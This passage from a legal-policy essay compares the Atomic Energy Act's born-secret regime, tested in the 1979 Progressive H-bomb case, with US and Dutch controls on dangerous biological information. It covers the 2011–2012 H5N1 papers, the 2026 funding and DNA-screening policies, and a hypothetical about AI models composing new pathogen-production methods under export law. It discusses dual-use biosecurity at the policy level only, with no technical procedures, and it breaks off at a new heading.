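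On June 15, in a second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren refused to lift the injunction. He followed an earlier case holding that classified information is not in the public domain until officials disclose it, and decided that a clerical error was not a disclosure. In his view, the newspaper and magazine articles were too speculative to count because only Morland's article described all three concepts accurately and in detail. Warren could not tell whether foreign scientists or spies had read the two reports, and he treated that uncertainty as a reason to keep the injunction, although the government was supposed to carry the burden of proof.

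Some of the evidence for Morland's accuracy came from the government's own lawsuit. In a public statement to the court, Defense Secretary Harold Brown confirmed that the article correctly described the bomb's basic principles. The Energy Department barred its weapons experts from confirming or denying such things, and the House committee called the release of this and a similar statement a serious breach of security. Scientists at the Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn to complain about the release, and the department classified their letter. Morland later admitted that some of the ideas the government had tried to suppress were wrong, and the magazine eventually printed a full page of corrections.

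In July the Supreme Court refused the magazine's request for a faster hearing of its appeal because the magazine had filed papers late. The Seventh Circuit Court of Appeals heard arguments on September 13. By then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, had written a letter containing substantially the same Restricted Data and sent it to three members of Congress and several newspapers. On September 15 the government obtained a restraining order against The Daily Californian, a student newspaper in Berkeley. The next day The Madison Press Connection printed the letter. Officials had not known that the paper had it.

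On September 17 the Justice Department abandoned both cases, saying that the publication of Hansen's letter had made them moot. Morland thought the letter was full of errors and that the government was using it as an excuse. Knoll wanted a ruling. In The Progressive's *Wrestling with Leviathan*, published that November, he described the magazine's efforts to stop the government from ending the case without one. Those efforts failed. The appeals court vacated the injunction, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc.*, and The Progressive ran the unaltered article as its cover story for November 1979.

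A settlement in September 1980 released about 95 percent of the secret court papers. The government prosecuted nobody. The magazine had to pay its own legal costs of about $250,000, and Warren refused to erase his orders from the record.

### What the ruling is worth as precedent

Warren's decision was a preliminary order by one trial judge. The government had to show only a reasonable likelihood that it would eventually win, and no trial followed. Other judges may find his reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow it, and they have had little occasion to test it because the government has brought no similar case.

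People have therefore drawn different lessons from the case. The Energy Department told Congress in 1980 that the Act had served as an "effective legal mechanism", because judges had enforced it in Wisconsin and California. Representative Paul McCloskey replied that the Act had not suppressed the information and called it "illusory". Both descriptions are fair. The government could get an order quickly, but as Hansen showed, an order against one publisher achieves little when other people can work out the same information.

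The case left open whether the Constitution allows information to be born secret. The House committee thought Warren had arguably accepted the idea implicitly, but considered the decision's value as precedent unclear. The First Amendment Encyclopedia, by contrast, holds that the decision still provides precedent for judgments about classified information. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) reads the Act as covering new private research on atomic weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes the case as a lost opportunity for the Supreme Court to decide whether such coverage is constitutional.

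### Two passages that matter for biology

Warren's fifth conclusion of law matters more for biology than anything he wrote about the Atomic Energy Act. He stated that the likely harm would justify an injunction "even in the absence of statutory authorization", citing Stewart's opinion and Near. If he was right, the government could ask a judge to block a dangerous biology paper by presenting evidence of the harm it would do, without needing a biological version of Restricted Data.

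A government lawyer would be unwise to depend on this conclusion. Warren already had a statute, so he didn't need the conclusion to decide the case. It also fits badly with his statement that the statute was the most vital difference from the Pentagon Papers case, where the government had relied on the president's inherent power and lost. Warren also cited Stewart's test as support, though he had weakened that test.

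The facts of a biological case could help either the government or the publisher. A small laboratory might be able to use a published method for making a virus more dangerous, so the harm could follow publication much sooner than it would with a hydrogen bomb, which would bring the case closer to the troopship example. But Warren saw no plausible reason for the public to know how the bomb worked, and he could not easily have said the same of research that vaccine developers and public health laboratories also need.

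The other passage mentions biology directly. The Federation of American Scientists, which Warren said counted half of America's Nobel laureates among its members, had filed a brief as an outside party. Warren reported its view that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies. Recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, might one day reveal "means of destruction that ought not be published" while raising questions that the public badly needed to discuss.

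This prediction came from the Federation, not the court, and has no legal force. The Federation raised the example while urging the magazine and the government to settle out of court, because it thought a courtroom was a poor place to reconcile secrecy with public debate. It was not asking for a power to censor biology. Warren followed the Federation's suggestion when he offered mediation before issuing the injunction.

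## What the law controls in biology

Some American laws on biology contain one or two of the Atomic Energy Act's five elements, such as criminal penalties for disclosure or government power over private information, but none makes information secret from the moment it is created. The Congressional Research Service notes that the United States has no overarching biosafety and biosecurity law with enforceable penalties beyond the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers only certain pathogens and toxins.

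### Classification

The rules for classification come from the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An official may classify information only if four conditions hold:

1. The official has the authority to classify.
2. The government owns, produces or controls the information, or someone produced it for the government.
3. The information belongs to one of eight categories.
4. The official can reasonably expect its release to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

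Biological information can easily fit the categories, since one covers weapons of mass destruction, which include biological weapons, and another covers scientific matters related to national security. But a private company's discovery, however dangerous, fails the second condition unless the company did the work for the government.

Officials also may not classify "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security". This rule protects most of biology. It may not protect the research that worries governments most, because a study of how a pathogen escapes a vaccine could be basic science and still be clearly related to national security.

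Secrecy under the order is more limited in time than under the Atomic Energy Act. It normally ends within 25 years, although officials can protect key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction for longer. The order lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new. The government made a similar argument about Howard Morland's article in The Progressive, but the order's rule applies only to material the government already controls.

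The rules are unclear for university scientists with federal grants. If they produce something they believe needs classification, the order requires them to protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. However, under National Security Decision Directive 189, agencies should have made that decision before awarding the grant. They are also supposed to review grants periodically, so an agency could try to classify an unexpected result, though the scientist may already have published it. Whether the government "controls" that result would probably depend on the terms of the grant.

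Directive 189 has survived at least one serious challenge. In early 2002 the Defense Department proposed that researchers get its approval before publishing or discussing unclassified work it had sponsored. It withdrew the proposal after scientists objected, according to the National Academies' *Information Restriction and Control Regimes*, a chapter in a 2004 report on biotechnology and terrorism. But the directive is a presidential policy, so a later president could replace it without Congress's approval.

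Officials have also tried to protect unclassified information that they consider "sensitive", but have had trouble defining the term. A 1999 Energy Department list of sensitive subjects, which guided staff and contractors on what they could discuss with foreigners, gave genome sequences and vaccines as examples. Those two examples would cover a large part of modern biology. Congress then set civil penalties for disclosing the department's "sensitive" information, but in January 2000 the department's chief lawyer concluded that the department could not enforce them because no law or regulation defined the term.

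### Organisms and weapons

The select agent rules determine who may possess, use or transfer listed pathogens and toxins. Laboratories must register with the government, and the people who handle the agents must pass a security check. A few kinds of experiment need official approval in advance. Unlike classification, these rules apply to private laboratories with no connection to the government, and some violations are crimes.

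The select agent rules do not control what a scientist learns or publishes. A laboratory must register before it can keep the bacterium that causes plague, but anyone can read the bacterium's full genome, which Nature published in October 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress did exempt information about who possesses select agents from public-records requests, but that exemption protects the government's files and does not require laboratories to keep the information secret.

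The biological weapons statute, section 175 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, makes it a crime to develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. It is a lesser offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, to knowingly possess an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies.

Section 175 can cover information only when someone knowingly helps a foreign state or an organisation acquire a biological weapon, which could include giving technical advice. Another section lets the government seek an injunction, a power similar to the one it used against The Progressive, but this injunction is aimed at weapons work and preparations for it. A journal article would be at risk only if publishing it amounted to knowingly helping someone obtain a weapon.

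### Teaching someone to make a weapon

Section 842(p) of the same title comes closest to a ban on disclosing biological weapons information. It covers teaching, demonstrating or distributing information on how to make or use a weapon of mass destruction, a term that includes any weapon involving a biological agent. It applies to private individuals and companies, regardless of the information's source.

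The law applies only to defendants with a certain intent or knowledge. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), prosecutors can show that the defendant intended the information to be used for a federal crime of violence, regardless of who received it. Alternatively, they can show that the defendant gave the information to a particular person, knowing that this person intended to use it for such a crime. The maximum penalty is 20 years' imprisonment and a fine of $250,000, or $500,000 for an organisation.

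A biologist who publishes a dangerous method for honest reasons does not violate section 842(p), even if they realise that a stranger might misuse it. The Atomic Energy Act is much easier to violate, because its lesser offence requires only a reason to believe that someone will misuse the data.

Congress took years to agree on this wording. Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb on the internet. That June, the Senate approved Senator Dianne Feinstein's proposal to ban sharing bomb-making information that the speaker intended or knew would be used for almost any federal crime. House and Senate negotiators dropped the ban from a terrorism bill and ordered a Justice Department study instead, then removed it from two defence bills.

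The department found that such recipes were readily available, that criminals had used them, and that Congress could fill the gaps in existing law without violating the First Amendment. The version Congress passed in 1999 was limited to crimes of violence. Under its knowledge test, the speaker must know that a particular recipient plans such a crime, so a general awareness that some reader might commit one isn't enough.

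### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gives the government its one power to stop a private biologist who means no harm from disclosing information. Under the Act, the government must impose a secrecy order on a patent application if an agency finds that disclosure would damage national security. The National Academies identify this Act and the Atomic Energy Act as the only two exceptions to the rule that the government can't classify private work.

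Some of these orders prohibit exports but allow other disclosures for legitimate business purposes, while the strictest prohibit all disclosure and require secure storage. An inventor who knowingly violates an order can go to prison for up to two years. Each order lasts no more than a year unless the government renews it, and the invention's owner can claim compensation.

The process has an obvious weakness because it begins with a patent application. If a biologist publishes first or never seeks a patent, the government has nothing to put under a secrecy order. Biologists, unlike nuclear inventors, have no duty to report an invention they don't try to patent.

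### What the 2026 funding policies require

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which replaced several older policies on July 20, 2026, restricts research through federal funding. It prohibits funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous in specified ways, and for life-sciences research in countries of concern. Projects that might produce a more dangerous agent can receive funding only after an independent body has reviewed them.

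The policy binds federal agencies, scientists who receive or apply for federal life-sciences money, and the institutions that receive it. A university with federal funding must check all of its life-sciences research, including privately funded projects, and report any risky projects to its main funding agency each year. But the prohibition covers only federally funded work, so a university might have to report a privately funded experiment without having to stop it.

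Institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, although refusing may hurt their chances of getting federal funds later. According to the policy's first footnote, stopping such research nationwide would require a new statute.

Institutions that break the rules can lose their current funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. False statements about compliance could also make them liable under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their own guidance. An earlier suspension of federal funding for this kind of research remains in effect until the new system is ready.

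Some of the conditions concern information. A scientist's plan for reducing a project's risks may include notifying journal publishers before submitting a paper, and institutions must avoid releasing information that would compromise national security. These conditions are hard to reconcile with Directive 189, which leaves unclassified fundamental research unrestricted unless a statute provides otherwise. The policy gives journals no new duties, but it suggests that editors consider a stricter review of risky papers.

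The policy is much more permissive about work done entirely on computers. Scientists may use federal money to build models and software, and even to design new forms of biological agents, unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved. The restrictions begin when a proposal includes plans to make or modify the organism in a laboratory. Under nuclear law, by contrast, a bomb design is Restricted Data even if nobody has built the bomb.

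The White House's new policy on high-risk life sciences calls for its science office to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology, but gives the group no power to approve or stop a project. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes this alternative to a funding ban as a new oversight body that will review how biologists use AI, though "oversight" may be too strong a word.

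To be certified under the November 2026 policy on synthetic DNA and RNA, suppliers must send every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of genetic code, to a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified. Suppliers must also check their customers' identities, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

Earlier rules relied mainly on suppliers' own assurances. Under the new policy, the government will publish a list of suppliers that meet the standard, according to the CITI Program's guide for research organisations, *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The policy also covers machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. Apart from limited offline use, these machines may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised.

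Full enforcement of the DNA screening policy begins in October 2027, but private laboratories, companies and individuals without federal funding will remain outside it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. The organisation wants Congress to combine two pending bills into a law that covers every supplier. According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy places duties on suppliers and customers, but not necessarily on developers of AI models or biological design tools.

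Screening requires the government to decide which biological information is dangerous. The standards institute will maintain a list of "sequences of concern" (stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins) and an algorithm for identifying them. This list is the nearest equivalent in biology to the Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data by subject, but it only affects what people can buy. A customer whose order is refused can still publish the sequence.

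The table below compares these instruments with the five elements of the Atomic Energy Act.

| Instrument | Defines information by subject | Secret from creation | Covers private information | Makes disclosure a crime | Allows an injunction against disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Yes | Yes | Yes, but disputed | Yes, with intent or reason to believe | Yes |
| Executive Order 13526 | Broad categories | No | No | Not by itself | No |
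| Select agent rules | No | No | No | No | No |
| Biological weapons statute (section 175) | No | No | Only as help with a weapon | Only as help with a weapon | Only against weapons work |
| Weapons-teaching ban (section 842(p)) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, with criminal intent or knowledge | No |
| Invention Secrecy Act | No | No | Patent applications only | Yes, after a secrecy order | Uses secrecy orders instead |
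| July 2026 research policy | No | No | Some reporting duties | No | No |
| November 2026 synthesis policy | For purchases only | No | No | No | No |

### Why biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data

The government never had the near-monopoly on biology that it had on nuclear information in 1946. Civilian agencies and the drug and farming industries were the main sponsors of American biology. The army's biological weapons programme at Fort Detrick, Maryland, was small and isolated from other research, and President Nixon ended it around 1970, just before genetic engineering became practical.

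When genetic engineering first alarmed the public, scientists voluntarily paused some experiments, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar, California, to agree on safety precautions. The Congressional Research Service credits the meeting with calming many public fears. The National Institutes of Health, the main federal sponsor of medical research, used the agreement as the starting point for its research rules. Biology therefore already had a system based on scientists' cooperation and funding rules when terrorism became the main concern in 2001.

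A law that covered "all data" on dangerous viruses would include much of the information that doctors and public health laboratories use. Governments spent heavily on secrecy and diplomacy to separate nuclear power from nuclear weapons, but biologists can't separate peaceful and military knowledge in the same way, because developing a vaccine and developing a weapon may require the same basic science.

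Biological work requires much smaller and cheaper equipment than making material for a nuclear bomb, which takes an industrial plant. A government can therefore guard the nuclear material even after the basic physics becomes public. In 2002, by contrast, researchers in New York reported that they had assembled a working poliovirus from genetic sequences ordered by mail.

Small-scale equipment makes secrecy harder to enforce because many laboratories could make a dangerous discovery. But it also strengthens the case for secrecy, because restricting the instructions matters more if officials can't reliably keep the materials from a terrorist.

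The First Amendment does not fully explain why US law treats nuclear and biological information differently, because Britain has no equivalent and draws a similar distinction. The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 makes it a crime to disclose information that might compromise the security of nuclear sites or nuclear material, if the person intends that result or is reckless about it. It also lets ministers prohibit disclosures about uranium enrichment.

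The British Act's provisions on pathogens mainly control the materials. Laboratories must notify the government before they keep or use listed pathogens and toxins. The police can demand information about security and who has access, and ministers can order a laboratory to exclude a particular person. This part of the Act does not prohibit scientists from publishing their findings.

### The case against government review

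After the 2001 anthrax letters killed five people in the United States, some people proposed that the government review biological research before publication. The National Academies rejected mandatory controls in 2004, concluding that they would be "difficult and expensive with little likely gain in genuine security".

In cryptography, the science of codes, the government tried to impose official review on academic papers, then accepted an informal compromise in which many cryptographers voluntarily sent their work to the National Security Agency before publication. The system worked partly because the field was so small. Its leading journal published about 20 papers a year, whereas in biology the American Society for Microbiology alone published 6,000. Cryptographers, unlike biologists, were also used to working with security agencies.

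The academies expected mandatory controls to drive away the people the government needed most. Secret projects would lose the graduate students and young researchers who do much of the work, because their universities refuse classified research. A vague category of "sensitive" research might also discourage scientists from doing the infectious disease research the country needs to defend itself against biological weapons. Some scientists might move abroad to continue the same work.

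The objection about lost talent is still convincing, because a country that avoids research on dangerous diseases will be less prepared for an attack or a natural epidemic. The number of papers is less of an obstacle than in 2004 because software can now help screen them, but someone would still have to decide which results are too dangerous. The academies also argued that foreign scientists already had much of the relevant knowledge. That is a good reason not to suppress old findings, but a weaker reason to release a new discovery that only one laboratory has made.

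Journals had already begun to review papers voluntarily. In 2002 the American Society for Microbiology received 13,929 manuscripts, gave 313 of them extra scrutiny because they involved select agents, and referred two to its full publication board. Because the society looked mainly at work on select agents, these figures may understate how many papers raise serious concerns. In 2001 its Journal of Virology had published an Australian experiment in which a modified mousepox virus unexpectedly infected vaccinated mice. Mousepox was not on the select agent list, so a review based on the list could easily have missed the paper.

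The academies recommended that committees at research institutions examine risky experiments, in place of government review. The government followed some of their recommendations by creating the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel that could give advice but had no power to stop a publication. In 2011 the panel had to decide what to recommend about two papers on bird flu.

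## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The papers came from Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin. The groups had separately produced H5N1 influenza viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists commonly use to study how flu spreads among people. H5N1, or bird flu, rarely infects humans and does not spread easily between them, but it often kills those who catch it. By February 2013, the World Health Organization had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2013), a report for Congress.

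The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had paid for both projects, but did not realise that the results could be misused until the groups submitted their papers. Each group chose a foreign journal, with Kawaoka submitting to Nature, in Britain, and Fouchier to Science, in the United States.

As in the case of The Progressive, officials wanted to prevent the publication of technical details that the authors had obtained lawfully. This time the American officials had no statute to rely on, though the Dutch officials did.

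### A request to leave out the details

In autumn 2011 the US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the papers. In 2005 the board had approved open publication of research on the reconstructed 1918 flu virus. This time it voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the NIH, passed the board's advice to the authors and editors in December. It asked them to publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) described these recommendations as "non-binding". Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, said it was the first such request he knew of in the life sciences, as CIDRAP's *US government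 urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* reported. (CIDRAP is an infectious disease centre that Osterholm directs.)

Neither the board nor the department could have ordered the changes. The board "had no legal authority to control the publication", according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, and the department had no authority over publishers. The department had earlier tried and failed to persuade a journal not to publish a paper.

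*Nature* and *Science* nevertheless delayed publication. Their editors would consider leaving out the details only if the government found a way to share them with researchers who needed them, according to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012).

More than 20 board members defended the request in a joint comment. They wrote that full publication could do significant harm that outweighed its benefits, according to The Scientist's *Federal Biosecurity Panel Speaks*. In their view, the general conclusions would be enough to warn the world that H5N1 could become a pandemic virus. Kenneth Berns, a microbiologist on the board, found the risk of misuse more frightening than in any earlier case the board had considered. He explained in Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* that the new strains might combine H5N1's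 high death rate with seasonal flu's rapid spread, and that vaccines and drugs might not be available or effective.

Gottron and Shea add that a published method can help people who lack the skill to do the original research, but that making these viruses would still have required further knowledge and skill.

### Why classification was not an option

Under National Security Decision Directive 189, classification was the only way the US government could bar publication of this kind of research. But the NIH had funded both projects as unclassified science, and the manuscripts had reached the journals by the time officials recognised the danger. Fouchier had also announced his findings at a conference in Malta that September.

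Executive Order 13526 also made classification difficult, since it covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The United States would have struggled to show that its grant to a Dutch hospital gave it control of the hospital's results. Secrecy would also have kept the details from foreign flu laboratories and health officials, who were among the people most likely to need them.

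In March 2012 the government adopted a policy meant to identify such research earlier. If other precautions were not enough, an agency was to consider asking for voluntary cuts to publications, classifying the research or ending its funding. The NIH then checked 785 projects on the pathogens and toxins that the policy covered and found 10 that raised concern, seven of them on influenza. The policy made classification more practical by letting agencies act before a manuscript existed, but it didn't give them power over research that received no federal money.

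### Why restricted sharing failed

The board's plan required a secure system to let approved scientists and health officials read the missing details. Someone would have had to choose the readers, store the information, send it across borders and punish leaks. According to *One Study, Two Paths*, Berns said that there was no good international mechanism for this and that no agency was willing to take it on.

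Export law made sharing harder still. Basic research is normally exempt from export controls, but it loses the exemption once scientists agree to limit access to it. Both research groups had reluctantly agreed to do so at the board's request, which made it legally harder to show the work to a few trusted colleagues than to publish it for everyone. *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012), from the Boston public broadcaster GBH, reports that when the board met again in March, foreign experts could read the revised papers only after the US and Dutch governments had issued special licences, and they had to return their paper copies afterwards.

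The World Health Organization also saw a diplomatic problem. Under an international agreement, countries share samples of flu viruses and receive some of the benefits of research on them. A country that had supplied samples might regard secret results as a breach of the agreement and stop sending more.

### The board changes its mind

In February 2012 the organisation held a meeting in Geneva that Fouchier and Kawaoka attended. Afterwards, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. They argued that the findings could help countries detect dangerous strains early and aid vaccine development.

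The US board considered revised versions of the papers on March 29 and 30. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides.

The majority thought the revised papers did not give anyone the means to do harm in the near future, because neither seemed to describe a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between mammals. New evidence suggested that the findings could help health officials monitor the virus. The majority also feared that withholding useful results would damage the international cooperation that pandemic preparations depend on.

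The six dissenters believed that Fouchier's paper did describe such a virus and that someone could misuse it soon. They also doubted that health officials could use the findings quickly, because existing monitoring could not detect a highly contagious flu before it spread. This answered the majority's claim about monitoring well, but it didn't address the risk that other countries would stop cooperating.

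The vote was only partly a judgement about the science. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, recalled officials telling members that the details could not be shared with only some people. This left full publication or none. In its own later account, the board said only that officials had not yet found a way to do this and were still looking.

Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that removing the middle option "kicked the can down the road". He also called the classified security briefing useless, according to Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*. The board still thought the papers could be misused and said there was a "critical need" for a way to share sensitive findings selectively. Some members may therefore have supported full publication only because the alternative was complete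 suppression, so the vote is weak evidence that the original request was mistaken.

In April the health secretary and the NIH's director accepted the board's advice, and Nature published Kawaoka's paper on May 2. The journal had commissioned its own assessment of the risks and benefits, which also favoured full publication. Its editors said they would not consider cutting key details from future papers or restricting who could read them. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* quotes David Fidler, a law professor, who thought the affair "looked dysfunctional" because the United States had paid for the research and then wanted to censor it.

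### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier's paper still needed Dutch approval, as the NIH's director acknowledged in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (Collins, 2012). The European Union's export regulation controlled H5N1 and the technology for developing, producing or using it. Dutch officials concluded that sending the manuscript to an American journal was an export that required a licence.

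At first, Fouchier told reporters that his team would "never apply" for a permit to publish a scientific paper, because doing so would set a precedent for censorship, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He also believed that *Science* would have a First Amendment right to publish the revised paper once he formally submitted it, and that the Dutch government was using export control to prevent this. If he had gone ahead without a licence, he could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015).

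On April 23 the government held an international meeting of experts on the risks and benefits of publication. Fouchier applied for an export licence the next day under protest, still arguing that the law exempted his work, as GBH's *Bird Flu Scientist Has Applied for Permit to Export Research* (2012) reported. The government granted the licence on April 27, as the responsible minister told parliament in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken, Landbouw en Innovatie* (Tweede Kamer, 2012). The licence had no conditions, and Science published the paper in June.

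### How the courts read the research exemption

Fouchier and his employer then went to court to challenge the licence requirement itself. They relied on two exemptions in the EU regulation. One covers information already in the public domain. The other covers "basic scientific research", meaning work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". Charatsis examines both exemptions in detail in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*.

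Fouchier argued that his aim was fundamental, since he wanted to understand how flu viruses become able to spread through the air. He added that his methods were already in the scientific literature. The foreign ministry replied that even if the project's overall aim was fundamental, its individual stages had practical aims. It also argued that known methods could produce new results, and that the journals' acceptance of the work showed that it was new.

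In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. It held that judges should read the exemptions narrowly because the regulation's main purpose was to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. According to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, the court found that making H5N1 airborne was "a practical goal" and so went beyond basic research. It also found that the work was not in the public domain, since Fouchier's team had made choices that led to entirely new results. The court accepted that licensing could delay science but gave more weight to preventing proliferation. It dismissed as hypothetical the objection that no other EU country would have demanded a licence.

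This reading makes the basic-research exemption very narrow. Most experiments try to make something happen, so a court could find a practical goal in almost any of them. Charatsis explains that the regulation's definition matches one in a manual that governments use for research statistics, and that the line between basic and applied work is too vague for officials and scientists to follow reliably. The American exemption covers both basic and applied research if scientists ordinarily publish the results.

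The public-domain exemption does little to help someone with a new discovery, because the main result of a new paper is not yet public. The court's reasoning resembles Judge Warren's in 1979. Fouchier and Howard Morland had each started from published material, and both courts focused on what they had added to it.

In July 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling without deciding whether the exemptions applied. It held that the district court should not have heard the case, because Fouchier had received his licence without restrictions and winning could not have improved his position. The appeal court would not give a ruling just because it might matter in future cases.

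That October, the health minister told parliament that the appeal ruling left the licensing system intact and that researchers had to check before publication whether they needed a licence (Ziengs and Schippers, 2015, *Vragen van het lid Ziengs (VVD) aan de Minister van Volksgezondheid*). The minister compared the rule with the long-standing limits on publishing the methods used in nuclear research.

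Applying the rule consistently would mean screening many papers. The European Society for Virology estimated that Dutch scientists alone published about 100 papers a year with information on listed pathogens. The society warned the European Commission that screening them all could delay findings that health authorities needed.

### Comparison with The Progressive

| | The Progressive, 1979 | US request, 2011–2012 | Dutch licence, 2012 |
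|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Atomic Energy Act | None | EU export regulation |
| Who could compel | A federal judge, at the government's request | Nobody | The Dutch government |
| Who had to comply | The magazine | Nobody | The author |
| How the restriction ended | The government dropped the case after another paper printed similar information | Officials withdrew the request after about four months | Officials granted a licence three days after the application |
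| What appeared | The unaltered article | Both papers, revised, with their methods and data | Fouchier's paper, without further conditions |

Nobody had to obey the American request, but it delayed the papers for about four months because the authors and both journals were willing to wait. A scientist who wanted to post the same results online could have ignored it.

The US government did not go to court to block publication. Warren had suggested in 1979 that a judge could stop a sufficiently dangerous publication even without a statute, but the bird flu papers would have been a poor test of that idea because the government's own advisers soon disagreed about how dangerous the papers were, and one of the journals was British.

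The Dutch government had a much stronger power. Like the Atomic Energy Act, its rule applied to privately held information on a listed subject and carried criminal penalties. It also required permission before publication. But it controlled exports rather than the knowledge itself, so Fouchier's results did not become secret as soon as he obtained them. The control also came late, because Science had received the first version of his manuscript months before he applied for the export licence.

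## Export controls on biological know-how and on AI models

Export controls are the closest American law comes to a general restriction on biological information in private hands. The government can impose a secrecy order only when there is a patent application, and the ban on teaching people to make weapons applies only if the teacher has a criminal purpose or knows that the recipient has one. But a company can break the export rules by showing an unpublished laboratory method to a foreign colleague. The Dutch government used European export controls to make Ron Fouchier apply for a licence for his bird flu paper. The American rules give scientists more freedom to publish, and with one exception they apply only when information leaves the country or reaches a foreigner.

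### What counts as controlled information

The Commerce Department's rules, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, and the State Department's stricter arms rules both cover some biology. Bloomfield and colleagues describe how they differ:

| | Commerce Department | State Department |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Export Administration Regulations | International Traffic in Arms Regulations |
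| Biological items | Listed pathogens and toxins, such as Nipah virus, the 1918 flu virus and ricin | Agents specifically designed or modified for military purposes |
| Controlled information | "Technology": what someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item | "Technical data": what someone needs to design, develop, produce or operate a defence article |
| Main exclusions | Published information and fundamental research | Public-domain information and general scientific principles |
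| Treatment of allies | Often no licence for the 43 countries of the Australia Group, which cooperate against chemical and biological weapons | Authorisation for almost every foreigner, because the exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia leave out biological agents |

"Technology" has a narrower meaning in these rules than in ordinary speech. An unpublished method for growing Nipah virus in quantity could qualify, but a hospital's confidential records of how Nipah spread through its wards probably would not, because nobody needs them to make the virus. The Commerce list also includes laboratory equipment. In January 2025 BIS added certain flow cytometers, which measure and sort cells, and some mass spectrometers, which identify molecules, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

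These rules also apply inside the United States, where sharing controlled information with a foreigner is a "deemed export" to that person's country. BIS goes by the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, and it does not treat permanent residents of the United States as foreign. If an American in Washington emails controlled test results to a British colleague in California, the email is an export to Britain. Under the Commerce rules it would often need no licence, because Britain belongs to the Australia Group. If the results concerned anthrax prepared for use as a weapon, the State Department's rules could require authorisation even for an informal conversation.

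The exclusions depend on whether the public can get the information, so a company's confidential test results generally do not qualify. This creates an odd incentive to publish, which the bird flu scientists also faced, because publishing a dangerous finding can be legally easier than sharing it with a few trusted foreigners.

### A new answer from old papers

AI models make the published-information exclusion much harder to apply. Suppose an American company trains a model only on published papers, and a Brazilian student in Boston asks it for a better way to produce a listed virus. The model combines one step from each of three papers into a method that nobody has published. The student is not a US permanent resident, and Brazil is outside the Australia Group.

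The method probably counts as technology, although a lawyer could object that a better method isn't necessary if older ones work. The company released it when the student read the answer, so the company needs an exclusion.

It would argue that every fact in the answer comes from a journal and that a patient reader could have combined the same three steps. The government would reply that the exclusion covers generally available information, and that this method was not available anywhere until the model wrote it for one customer. Bloomfield and colleagues are right to be careful in saying only that such combinations "may constitute new controlled information".

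The company could also argue that anyone may use its model, so anyone could get the method by asking. This is less convincing, because nobody else has asked and the model might answer differently next time. The exclusion for fundamental research does not fit well either, since no scientist did the work intending to publish it.

A court might look at what the model had added to its public sources, as the courts did with Morland and Fouchier, and that approach would favour the government. But neither ruling gives an American company a threshold for how much novelty turns a summary of the literature into a controlled method. A model produces answers with varying degrees of novelty every day, and the company cannot apply for a licence to release an answer before the model has written it.

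### How the rules can hinder safety testing

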